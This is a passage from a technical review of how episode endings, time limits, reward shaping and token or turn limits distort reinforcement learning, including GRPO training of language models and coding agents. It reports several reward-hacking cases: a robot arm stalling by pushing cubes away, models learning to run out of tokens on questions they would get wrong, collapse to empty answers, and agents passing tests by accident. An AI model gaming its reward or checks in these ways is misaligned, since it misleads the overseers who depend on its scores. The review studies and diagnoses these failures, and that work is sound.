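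In one version of this curriculum, the time limit was 50 steps per cube. When the second cube began to count, the arm placed the first cube correctly and collected the bonus. It then used the second cube to push the first one away, so the stack stayed unfinished and the episode continued. In another hack from the same experiments, the arm collected all three one-time bonuses with a single cube.

Anca and colleagues attribute the pushing to how their learner gathers data. It runs thousands of copies of the task and updates the policy after a fixed number of steps in each, which they call the horizon length. At first, this update window was as long as the episode. When the arm finished early, its copy of the task reset, and the rest of the window covered the start of a new episode, when the cubes are far from their targets and the penalties are high. They say the agent maximized its reward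 over the window, and stalling kept those early penalties out of it.

To fix this, they raised the bonuses for each cube and for the whole goal. This encouraged the arm to finish, but when they set the bonuses too high, it threw the cubes towards the targets without building a tower.

The explanation is incomplete, because a return that stops at termination includes no reward from the next episode, even when both episodes are in the same window. The return for the step that completes the stack should therefore equal that step's reward. Nearly all the other per-step terms are penalties, so an agent trained on such returns would lower its return by stalling. Either the returns must have included reward from after the reset, or the arm was gaining from the pushing in some other way.

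The learner may have ignored the termination signal when it added up rewards along the window, or it may have treated success as truncation and bootstrapped from the first state after the reset. Anca and colleagues call their task an "infinite-horizon setting with early stopping", which would fit either mistake, but they do not say how the code handled returns at success. A third possibility is that the arm could earn a bonus again by putting back a cube it had pushed away, which would make the pushing an ordinary repeating exploit that required no leak. The bonuses were supposed to be one-time, but the single-cube hack shows that the code did not always award them as intended.

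Even a leak would explain the behaviour only if the learner counted the new episode's early penalties and largely missed its later bonuses. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus 50 steps away keeps about 61% of its weight, so an accurate critic would have favoured finishing and starting again, but an inaccurate one might not have. The smoothing they used gives direct weight mostly to about the next 17 observed rewards and relies on the critic's estimates for the rest. Those estimates would have been least reliable just after the change from one cube to two.

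They also compared several settings, each trained for 3 billion steps with two cubes that counted:

| Longest episode | Update window | Accuracy | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90% | 58 |
| 50, then 100 | 50, then 100 | 67% | 62 |
| 100 | 10 | 0% | 100 |
| 100 | 50, then 100 | 71% | 64 |

The top row shows that a window spanning several episodes is not enough to produce the hack, contrary to the simplest reading of their account. Episodes there averaged 58 steps in a window of 100, so many windows must have spanned more than one episode, yet the arm completed the stack 90% of the time. The table does support their practical advice to use the full length from the start instead of increasing it in stages.

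The results are weaker evidence of how often the hack occurred, because accuracy does not distinguish a robot arm that stalls from one that never learned to stack. Every episode in the 0% row ran to the limit, which would fit both explanations. Anca and colleagues argue that when the window is shorter than the solution, the learner has no complete example to learn from. Printing the return that the learner computes for the final step of a successful episode, and comparing it with the reward for that step, would test for the leak itself.

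### Learned rewards that favour one ending

Designers sometimes set the sign of the reward unintentionally. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. If $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, one common reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, and another is $\log D$, which is always negative. Both formulas reward imitation, but the choice between them also determines whether the agent gains from a longer episode.

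*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent can also step back from state 2 to state 1 and repeat the first move before it finishes. With the positive formula and a fully trained discriminator, the first move earns about 0.30, reaching the goal earns about 0.48, and stepping back earns almost nothing. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route returns about 0.77 and the route with one detour returns about 1.06. The agent earns more by taking the detour than by copying the expert exactly, unless $\gamma$ is below roughly 0.73.

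They also tested how much an agent could achieve from the sign of the reward alone. They gave the simulated hopping robot an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every action, so the reward was the same positive number on each step. The robot's episodes end when it falls. Without demonstrations or information about hopping, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

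The same positive reward fails when the task calls for speed. An agent trained with it failed completely on two tasks in which a robot arm had to reach a block or push one block against another. People in virtual reality had supplied 600 demonstrations. A third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but early in training the discriminator easily recognizes the agent's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative and agents commonly learn to end the episode early.

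Kostrikov and colleagues blame the zero that standard methods silently assign to everything after termination. They add an absorbing state, an imaginary state that the agent enters when the episode terminates and never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward $r_a$ for it. The return from the final step becomes

$$r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

If the expert finishes quickly, the discriminator learns to treat the absorbing state, which represents being finished, as expert-like and rewards it. The agent then learned the robot-arm tasks quickly from the same kind of demonstrations. In practice, the learner estimated the absorbing state's value step by step, because calculating it directly from the formula was much less stable.

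The maintainers of imitation, an open-source library of methods that learn from demonstrations and human preferences, think this correction is insufficient. Someone has to design each termination rule by hand, and the rule reveals information about the reward. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the episode ends when the pole falls, so longer episodes are better. In MountainCar, it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so shorter episodes are better. An algorithm can solve either task by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. Removing the bias only lets all algorithms use this information equally.

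The library therefore stops with an error if a user trains its adversarial or preference-based methods on episodes of variable length. Methods that copy individual actions are exempt because they don't use information about where an episode ends. Users can override the error, and the maintainers accept some reasons for doing so, such as studying the bias, or ending an episode when a robot falls over while training it on a task as complex as a Rubik's cube. In the second case, they ask users to disclose that the ending rule helped.

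Variable-length episodes avoid wasting the learner's time in states where the outcome is already settled. Fixed-length episodes remove only what the agent could gain by choosing when to stop, so they don't prevent exploits that the agent repeats for more reward.

### What reward shaping leaves behind at the cut-off

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping rewards do not alter which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that might measure how close it is to the goal, and adds this reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$:

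$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, no other added reward is safe in general except a rescaling of the original reward. But the guarantee holds only if the task never ends or its final state has zero potential, and a time limit can break it.

Adding up the shaping rewards over an episode of $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

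The potential of each state between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The agent cannot change $\Phi(s_0)$, because its actions do not affect where the episode starts, but it can change $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which rewards it for the state it is in when time runs out. In an endless task with $\gamma$ below 1 and a bounded potential, this last term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

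Suppose the potential measures straight-line distance to a goal, and a dead end behind a wall has a potential of 10. Standing there earns no real reward. Honest play earns 2 after discounting and ends in a state with zero potential. Leaving out $\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for both, the dead end returns the following at $\gamma = 0.99$:

| Time limit | Residue at the dead end | Honest return |
|---|---|---|
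| 25 | 7.8 | 2 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 2 |

The dead end earns the higher return for limits up to 160 steps. With discounting, this exploit earns less as the episode gets longer, unlike a loop, so an auditor who tests only long episodes would miss it. The gain does not shrink if rewards are undiscounted, as in the earlier comparison of progress rewards, where the agent that met three-quarters of its subgoals and then waited until the limit kept 0.75.

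*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. One has a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no real reward but a potential of 1,000. Shaping makes the goal with no real reward the better choice whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.10. Grześ corrects this by setting $\Phi(s_T) = 0$ in whatever state the episode ends, including a state where the step limit cuts it off. The same state keeps its usual potential when the agent passes through it partway through another episode. Setting the final shaping reward to zero instead, as he had once proposed, does not work, because the potential of the second-to-last state then remains in the sum of shaping rewards.

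With the correction, the shaping reward at the last step is $-\Phi(s_{T-1})$. This cancels the potential the agent has built up, so the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every policy.

Whether to apply the correction at a time limit depends on how the learner treats the cut-off. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) restates a result from Ng and colleagues that shaping lowers the value of each state by exactly its potential. A learner that bootstraps at the cut-off therefore adds

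$$\gamma^T\big(V(s_T) - \Phi(s_T)\big)$$

where $V$ is the value without shaping. The second part cancels the residue, provided the critic is accurate. If an engineer also sets the final potential to zero, the learner subtracts $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ with nothing to offset it, and the agent loses reward for being close to the goal when time runs out. The potential should therefore be zero at every termination, but at a truncation only if the learner does not bootstrap there.

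The penalty of 1 per step that made quitting attractive is a case of the same problem. A potential of 100 in every state gives, at $\gamma = 0.99$, a shaping reward of $99 - 100 = -1$ on each step. Over $N$ steps the discounted total is $-100 + 100 \times 0.99^N$, and the residue, $100 \times 0.99^N$, is larger the sooner the agent ends the episode. Setting the final potential to zero makes the total −100 for every episode length, as does the absorbing state of Kostrikov and colleagues if its reward is also −1. Either change also removes the penalty's incentive to finish quickly, so a designer who wanted speed would have to rely on discounting the final bonus.

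The correction can also slow down learning. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks where the only real reward is at the goal. Until the agent first reaches the goal, all corrected episodes from the same start have the same return, however close they came, so the returns give the agent no lasting incentive to approach it. The paper's method therefore keeps the potential at the end of the episode, although shaping may then change the best policy. This is reasonable while an agent is still exploring, but anyone who does it should measure the final policy on the real reward alone.

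### Checks before and during training

- Write scripts that quit at once, idle until the cut-off, finish as fast as possible, and wait beside the goal until the last step. Compare their returns at the training limit and at a much longer one.
- Train briefly with a constant reward of +1 per step, then with −1. If either agent scores well on the task, the ending rule is supplying much of the signal.
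- Print the learner's return for the last step of several successful episodes. It should equal the reward for that step, plus any deliberate absorbing-state value.
- Record how often the agent undoes a completed subgoal, and how long it stays within a step or two of finishing.
- Add up the discounted shaping rewards for whole episodes. Where the learner does not bootstrap, the total should depend only on the starting state.

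## Scoring language-model answers cut off by a token limit

A hopping robot receives reward throughout an episode for the distance it covers, but a language model solving a mathematics problem usually receives its whole reward at the end, when a checker compares its final answer with the correct one. If a token limit cuts the model off first, the checker has no answer to compare, and the engineer must decide how to treat the unfinished attempt. The common choices are to score it as wrong, leave it out of the training update (loss masking), or subtract a penalty that grows as an answer nears the limit.

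All of these have side effects. Some are reward hacking, and others are optimization bias, where the learner drifts because of which attempts it learns from or how much weight it gives them. The difference matters to engineers because better scoring does not correct a biased sample of attempts.

### Advantages within a group

Most experiments on this question use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that trains without a critic. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, a checker gives each one a score $r_i$, and the learner compares that score with the rest of the group:

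$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage, and every token in the answer gets the same one. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Without a critic, the learner has no estimate of future reward to bootstrap from at the cut-off, so the score and the mask determine how it treats truncated answers.

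Suppose a model writes eight answers. Three are right and score 1, three are wrong and score 0, and two are truncated. The table leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which rescales the group's scores without changing their order.

| Treatment of truncated answers | Right | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Mask, but count as 0 in the average | +0.625 | −0.375 | no update |
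| Mask, and leave out of the average | +0.5 | −0.5 | no update |
| Score −1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −1.125 |

If an unfinished answer scores zero, training treats it exactly like a wrong one. Under either mask, an unfinished answer has no direct effect on training, but a wrong one still becomes less likely, so running out of tokens avoids the penalty for a wrong answer.

Suppose a model is close to the limit and still unsure of the answer. It can guess, with a chance $q$ of being right, or continue until the limit stops it. If the group average stays at 0.375, a guess has an expected advantage of $q - 0.375$. When truncated answers score zero, continuing has an advantage of −0.375, so guessing is better whenever $q$ is above zero. In the second row of the table, continuing has an advantage of zero, so guessing is better only if $q$ is above 37.5%. In the third row, the threshold is 50%. The model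 does not calculate these thresholds, but training that repeatedly makes wrong guesses less likely and does not update on unfinished answers teaches it to continue to the limit when it is unsure.

The two masks also differ in their effect on finishing. In the second row, the advantages of the right answers sum to +1.875 and those of the wrong answers to −1.125, a net push of +0.75 towards finishing. In the third row, the advantages sum to zero, so there is no net push towards finishing.

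A penalty of −1 strongly discourages running out of tokens, but it also weakens the signal against wrong answers, changing their advantage from −0.375 to −0.125. If truncated answers outnumber right ones, the advantage of a wrong answer becomes positive. With two right, three wrong and three truncated answers, the average score is −0.125, so each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.125, and training reinforces it for being short enough to finish.

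### The dispute over masking

*DAPO*, a training recipe that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in March 2025, argues for masking truncated answers. The recipe scores right answers 1 and wrong ones −1, and by default it had also given truncated answers a punitive score. *DAPO* argues that this penalty adds noise to training because sound reasoning can lose reward only for being long. Masking raised the accuracy of a model with 32 billion parameters from 30% to 36% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

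The same recipe includes a gradual penalty, which the learner adds to the score for correctness. For an answer of $|y|$ tokens it is

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{up to 16,384 tokens} \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & \text{between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens} \\[6pt] -1 & \text{beyond that} \end{cases}$$

Generation stops at 20,480 tokens, and a length penalty lowers the scores of answers that approach this limit. A right answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5 instead of 1, and a right answer that barely fits scores about 0, which is better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. The developers added techniques one at a time. Accuracy rose from 38% to 41% when they added this penalty, and the complete recipe reached 50%.

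*Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, a practitioner's essay by kalomaze, argues against masking overlong answers because people who use a model do not throw them away. In kalomaze's view, masking therefore optimizes the model for a filtered set of attempts that it will never have in use, and puts no pressure on it to avoid whatever the filter removes. The essay accepts scoring truncated answers as failures. It also accepts the gradual penalty, because that penalty favours a short right answer over a long one.

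The essay also objects that *DAPO* computes the group average before it masks, so a truncated answer lowers the average but is then ignored. This is inconsistent, but in the example above it also produces the net push towards finishing. Taking truncated answers out of the average, with no other change, would remove that push.

The essay's evidence is weaker than its argument. It quotes the documentation of verl, the software behind *DAPO*, which reports that the best run did not use the mask. It also cites Open-R1, a Hugging Face project that used masking and saw rewards rise while test results got worse. The project's team attributed this to small batches. kalomaze disputes their reading of the curves but concedes that there are too many confounding variables to blame the mask.

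Whether to score truncated answers as wrong or mask them from the loss depends largely on what they contain. If most are good reasoning that needed another thousand tokens, scoring them as wrong is unfair and adds noise to the reward. But *DAPO* observes that excessively long answers often contain gibberish and repeated words, and masking leaves those unpenalized too.

### What the masking experiments found

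In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) directly compared the first three rows of the table. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (8K). When they left truncated answers out of the average, accuracy among finished answers rose as intended, but the share of truncated answers also rose steadily and accuracy over all answers fell.

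They call this "a form of reward hacking", and the label fits. This mask trains the model to improve its accuracy among finished answers, which it can do by not finishing the questions it would get wrong. The curves would also fit another explanation, that answers grew longer only because nothing discouraged length. Checking whether the model usually gets the unfinished questions wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

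The mask that kept truncated answers in the average gave results between those of the other mask and no mask, as expected from the net push towards finishing. The researchers then tested all three models with a limit of 32K tokens, which answers rarely reach, and found that they were equally accurate. Training without a mask also made answers much shorter, so the researchers used no mask in their final models.

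NVIDIA researchers reached a different result at the same limit. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, trained a model in stages with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K, and compared masking with a negative score at each stage. Masking clearly helped at 8K, where about 30% of answers were truncated at first. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K the model trained without it did better:

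| Test, with a 32K limit | Masked in the last stage | Negative score in the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 45.1 | 48.0 |

The mathematics differences are small. Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points even after 64 attempts per problem, so a gap of 1.2 could easily be chance. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Still, the masked model scored lower on all four tests, and the last gap is nearly three points. With a 64K limit at test time, the gaps on the two AIME tests shrink to 0.6 and 0.3, so part of the masked model's deficit in mathematics probably came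 from answers that hit the token limit.

The NVIDIA pattern makes sense if many answers truncated at 8K are sound attempts that needed more tokens, while those truncated at 32K have more often gone wrong. A negative score would then be mostly noise at 8K but appropriate at 32K. This does not explain why Skywork's researchers saw no benefit at 8K, even though about 40% of their answers were truncated at the start of training. The two teams began from different models and used different questions, and neither experiment isolates the effects of those differences.

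In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba and several universities tested common techniques one at a time on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Masking cut-off answers made the models' answers more accurate and clearer on short and medium-length reasoning tasks but helped little on long ones. This gives *DAPO*'s position some support, but only where answers usually fit within the token limit.

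A compromise is to mask only some truncated answers. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code. They masked a truncated answer only if the checker had not found it incorrect and its last 128 tokens did not repeat the previous 128, and they masked only a random share of the answers that met both conditions. An answer stuck in a loop was therefore not masked, and it had a negative advantage whenever another answer in its group succeeded.

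Masking more answers made answers grow faster and brought their length closer to the limit. Masking 30% of the qualifying answers made answers grow about as fast as masking every truncated answer did. With full masking, test performance rose quickly and then fell quickly, while lighter masking took longer to reach a higher peak. Selective masking was more stable than full masking or none, and it ended with higher performance.

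These curves support the essay's main claim that a mask removes the pressure against running out of tokens, and they show why someone might want to remove that pressure for a while. They are weaker evidence of how large the benefit is. In the headline comparison, a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 23.3% of programming problems instead of 20.4%, but that comparison also included a different way of setting the sampling temperature.

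### Better reasoning or just shorter answers?

A token limit also distorts the curve that engineers use to judge whether training works. He and colleagues show this by splitting a model's accuracy on each question into two factors:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of answers that finish} \times \text{accuracy of those that finish}$$

If 60% of answers finish and 70% of those are right, accuracy is 42%. If training raises the share of answers that finish to 90% but lowers the share of finished answers that are right to 60%, accuracy rises to 54%, and the training curve shows a healthy-looking gain of 12 points.

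Something close to this happened in their own training at 8K. Over the first 100 steps, training accuracy rose mainly because far fewer answers hit the limit, while accuracy among finished answers fell sharply, recovering only later. This fall could have happened without the model getting worse at mathematics, because a model that starts to finish harder questions will get a larger share of its finished answers wrong.

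Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, went further and removed correctness from the reward. Their length penalty was

$$R = -\frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{token limit}}$$

so the learner never found out whether an answer was right. They trained the model Qwen3-8B this way under a 4K limit and tested it on AIME 2024 as they went:

| | Before training | At its best |
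|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.25% | 42.9% |
| Truncated answers | 98.3% | 47.1% |
| Mean length in tokens | 4,092 | 3,073 |

A reward with no information about mathematics had apparently multiplied the model's mathematical ability by 34. In fact the ability was there already. With 32K tokens, the untrained model solved 63.3% of the 2026 AIME, and at 4K it almost never got as far as an answer. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO with a correctness reward under the same limit, the resulting model averaged 62.6% over six mathematics tests, compared with 63.1% for the length penalty. Nearly all of what the correctness reward appeared to teach at 4K was available from a reward for brevity. (They did choose the best checkpoint of each run by its AIME 2024 accuracy, so somebody had to know the right answers.)

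The researchers do not attribute the gain in accuracy to the penalty alone. In a control run, they shuffled the penalties among the answers in each batch, so that an answer's reward no longer depended on its own length. Accuracy still rose for a while before it collapsed.

The improvement did not last. The highest possible value of this reward is zero, for an answer with no tokens, and continued training headed there. The full course is easiest to follow in a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained under a 16K limit:

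| Training step | Mean length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,310 | 25.3% |
| 65 | 8,015 | 25.5% |
| 85 | 4,195 | 18.0% |
| 90 | 954 | 8.3% |
| 125 | 0 | 0% |

In a repeat run with Qwen3-8B that gave every token equal weight, accuracy reached 38.75% at step 165 and had fallen to zero 15 steps later. An empty answer is a clear case of reward hacking, because it gets the best possible score and is useless. The phase before the collapse is harder to classify, because the same pressure made the model more useful to anyone limited to 4K tokens. An engineer who stopped training at the peak would get that benefit but would be mistaken about what the model had learned.

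A cheap check separates the two explanations before anyone trains anything. When an answer hits the limit, the tester can close the model's reasoning, insert a cue such as "Final Answer:", and allow a few more tokens. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, did this with an untrained model, Qwen3.5-4B, and also trained a copy of it with GRPO under a 4K limit. With about 4K tokens for each answer, the results were:

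| | Untrained | Untrained, with a forced answer | Trained at 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4.0% | 60.3% | 67.2% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.6% | 9.4% | 35.9% |

On the science questions, cueing the model to answer, without the training, closed most of the gap that training appeared to create. The forced answers scored well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because the model had often settled on an answer and kept writing. On AIME, forcing an answer recovered only about a quarter of the gain, because training had taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens.

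### What models lose when they train at a fixed limit

The main subject of Zavidnyi and colleagues, at JetBrains Research and the Czech Technical University, is what such a model does later with more tokens. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics under limits of 4K and 8K and scored every truncated answer as zero. They then tested the results on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025 under limits up to 64K. The accuracies for the trained models are averages over three training runs:

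| Limit at test time | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.1% | 7.8% | 38.9% | 65.6% | 78.3% |
| Trained at 4K | 35.9% | 44.3% | 47.6% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Trained at 8K | 24.3% | 50.2% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.7% |

At its own training limit, each trained model scores far higher than the original. At 64K, the model trained at 4K scores 30 points lower than the original, and the one trained at 8K scores 25 points lower. The trained models had stopped using the extra tokens, writing 5,000 and 6,200 on average at 64K, while the original wrote 27,300. A limit meant to save computation had become part of how the models behave, which the paper calls budget internalization.

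They found the same crossover in two other small models, Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, and in all 18 training runs. It also appeared when they trained on a varied set of computer-generated puzzles instead of competition problems.

The loss depends on whether long reasoning was useful. On graduate-level science, the Qwen model trained at 8K scored only 2.2 points below the original at 64K, with answers less than half as long. On programming problems, it scored 1.0 point lower, with answers about a fifth as long. One of the Nemotron models gained 4 points on science.

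The researchers tried to restore the trained model's accuracy by deleting its final answer, appending the word "Wait", and letting it continue, up to four times. Its AIME accuracy at 64K did not change. They take this as evidence that training compressed the reasoning itself and did not merely teach the model to stop early. The evidence is limited because the model added only about 2,600 tokens, which left it far short of the 27,300 the original model used.

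Stating the limit in the prompt did not help either. The original model still wrote 23,400 tokens when told that it had 4K. A version trained with this message shortened its answers from 5,600 tokens to 2,500 when it saw the message, but its accuracy fell from 52% to 38%. It still wrote short answers without the message, so it had not learned to apply the limit only when told to.

### How the scoring rule changes the loss

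To find the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues repeated the 8K training several times and changed one thing in each run. These are the AIME results for the scoring rules:

| Treatment of truncated answers in training | Accuracy at 8K | Accuracy at 64K |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Score 0 | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Mask | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Gradual penalty over the last 512 tokens | 44.2% | 50.0% |
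| Force an answer and score it | 7.0% | 77.2% |

Each rule had a single training run, and the 95% confidence interval for most of these figures is about ±10 points. The differences at 64K between scoring zero, masking and a gradual penalty could therefore be due to chance, although their order matches what the group arithmetic predicts. The 20-point lead of forced answers over scoring zero is much too large to be due to chance.

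Surprisingly, most of the loss remained even when masking removed the punishment for long answers, which suggests that the punishment was not the main cause. Masking doesn't reward long answers, so training still reinforces only correct answers that fit into 8K tokens.

Forcing an answer allows a long attempt to earn a reward. The learner closes the truncated reasoning, lets the model write up to 120 more tokens, and scores the result. This is a rough substitute for bootstrapping at the cut-off, since it replaces the missing reward with an estimate of the attempt's value, but that estimate reflects the value of stopping there rather than continuing. The outcome also resembles that of partial-episode bootstrapping because the model behaves as if the limit were not part of the task. It kept nearly all of its accuracy at 64K tokens and learned nothing about finishing within 8K tokens.

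Is budget internalization reward hacking? On the broad definition by Skalse and colleagues it could be, if the designer's real aim is accuracy at 64K. Training raised the measured reward and lowered the thing the designer wanted. But the model did not fool the checker, and its accuracy at 8K really did improve. More importantly, the researchers could reproduce the loss without any reward. They fine-tuned the original model to imitate its own right answers, using two sets of examples of at most about 4K tokens:

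| Examples to imitate | Accuracy at 8K | Accuracy at 64K |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that ended naturally within 4K | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Longer reasoning, cut at 4K, with a forced right answer | 18.5% | 40.4% |

Both sets contain short, correct examples, but only the artificially shortened set damaged the model, and it did more damage than reinforcement learning had. Imitation has no score to exploit, so "optimization bias" describes the problem better than "reward hacking". The token limit determines which successful examples the model learns from, and it learns from shortened ones to stop in the middle of a problem.

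The researchers ruled out a better-known optimization bias in GRPO as the cause. Standard GRPO divides each answer's update by the answer's length, so it reinforces each token of a short correct answer more strongly than each token of a long one. When the researchers divided by a fixed number instead, accuracy barely changed, at 48.4% at 8K and 55.6% at 64K.

Two other changes did reduce the loss, at a price. One was a penalty for drifting away from the original model (a KL penalty). At the stronger of two settings, it kept accuracy at 64K up to 70.1%, but accuracy at 8K reached only 32.4%. The other was to train on easier questions:

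| Training questions | Truncated at 8K before training | Gain at 8K | Loss at 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 24% | 11.6 points | 6.8 points |
| DeepScaleR (competition problems) | 79% | 41.3 points | 22.3 points |
| Nemotron-RL-Math-v2 (harder still) | 99% | 34.2 points | 24.2 points |

The question sets differ in more than length, but the pattern suggests that an engineer can estimate the risk in advance by measuring how many of the untrained model's answers the limit would cut off.

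This may also explain why He and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. Their 8K stage cut mean answer length from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with comparable accuracy at 32K. Initially, about 40% of their answers were truncated, roughly half the share in the JetBrains experiment with competition problems. When they raised the limit, length and accuracy immediately began to rise again. In a separate comparison, a run that started at 8K and moved to 16K reached the same accuracy as one that used 16K throughout, and it saved about 100 hours of training. A short limit may therefore do little lasting harm as a first stage. Zavidnyi and colleagues stopped at the short limit, so their results don't show whether further training with a higher limit would restore a model that had already lost 25 or 30 points.

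## Scoring agents that run out of turns or time

When a token limit cuts off a mathematics answer, the checker has no final answer to mark. A coding agent, however, edits files as it works, so the checker can still run the tests on the files as the agent left them. Sometimes the tests pass, and the engineer then has to decide whether to reward an agent that fixed the program but never declared the job finished.

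### Three limits at once

In each turn, an agent's model writes some reasoning and a command, and the environment returns the output. An attempt can run out of turns, tokens (the model's context can hold only so many) or wall-clock time. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 50 turns, about 65,000 tokens and 45 minutes, and ended each attempt at the first limit it reached.

Staying within one limit can make an agent hit another. Shorter turns save tokens, but the agent may then need more turns. A slow software build takes up time while using hardly any tokens.

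Time limits also depend on things the agent does not control. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) normally gave each attempt an hour and ran every task as a group of eight parallel attempts. On coding and terminal tasks, once 80% of a group had finished, it stopped any other attempt that reached 40 minutes. The same sequence of actions could therefore finish in one group and time out in another.

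### One patch under four rules

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the same bug. One attempt submits a patch that passes the tests, and two submit patches that fail. In the fourth, the agent fixes the bug by turn 30 without noticing, then edits unrelated files until the limit stops it at turn 100. Its patch still passes. If the learner compares each score with the group average, the advantages are:

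| Rule for the unfinished attempt | Submitted, passes | Submitted, fails | Unfinished, passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Mask, but count as 0 in the average | +0.75 | −0.25 | no update |
| Full reward | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reduced reward (0.8) | +0.55 | −0.45 | +0.35 |

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so none of these rules can credit the 30 useful turns differently from the 70 aimless ones.

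Scoring unfinished attempts as zero discourages both the aimless editing and the repair. The agent learns to submit before the limit, even without checking its work, because an untested patch can never score worse than an unfinished attempt. It can also learn to avoid the long investigations that hard bugs need.

With masking, an unfinished attempt contributes nothing to training. Only submitted patches can receive a positive advantage, but an agent that predicts its patch may fail can avoid the −0.25 by never submitting it.

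Full reward still credits a long repair, but it reinforces the 70 aimless turns as strongly as the fix and gives the agent no reason to submit.

With the reduced reward, the agent has some reason to submit. If its patch has a 60% chance of passing now, working until the limit increases its expected reward only if that raises the chance above 75%. If the chance is already above 80%, working until the limit can't increase the expected reward. But the aimless turns still get a positive advantage, and a broken patch scores zero whether or not the agent submits it.

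### Masking every attempt that hits a limit

Together AI and the Agentica team released the coding agent *DeepSWE* in July 2025. They trained it from the open model Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 software tasks, using only reinforcement learning. An attempt scored 1 if its patch passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. They extended *DAPO*'s mask for overlong answers to any attempt that reached the maximum context, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute timeout. They call this compact filtering.

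The developers' main argument is that an agent can pass by accident. It may fix the bug in its first ten steps, fail to realize it, and go on to change random files. If the final state passes and earns a reward, training also reinforces the random changes. The developers say that reward collapses as such habits build up. If an agent can earn reward only by deliberately submitting its work, they expect it to test that work more carefully first.

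They compared training with and without the filter on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and report that filtering prevented or delayed the collapse. They show the effect in a chart but do not discuss its size. The comparison supports the filter but does not show why it helped, because scoring every unfinished attempt as zero would also have stopped the rewards for accidental passes. A third run with that rule would show whether masking adds anything.

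The developers also credit the filter with spreading the agent's reasoning over more steps. In a run with the filter on, responses became shorter while the number of steps rose. However, Zhang and colleagues saw a similar change without masking attempts that ran out of budget. When building new software features, their agent went from 77 to 111 turns per attempt, while its output per turn fell from 514 to 333 tokens. On bug-fixing tasks, both the number of turns and the output per turn rose, so the type of task may matter more than the masking.

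### A collapse without the mask

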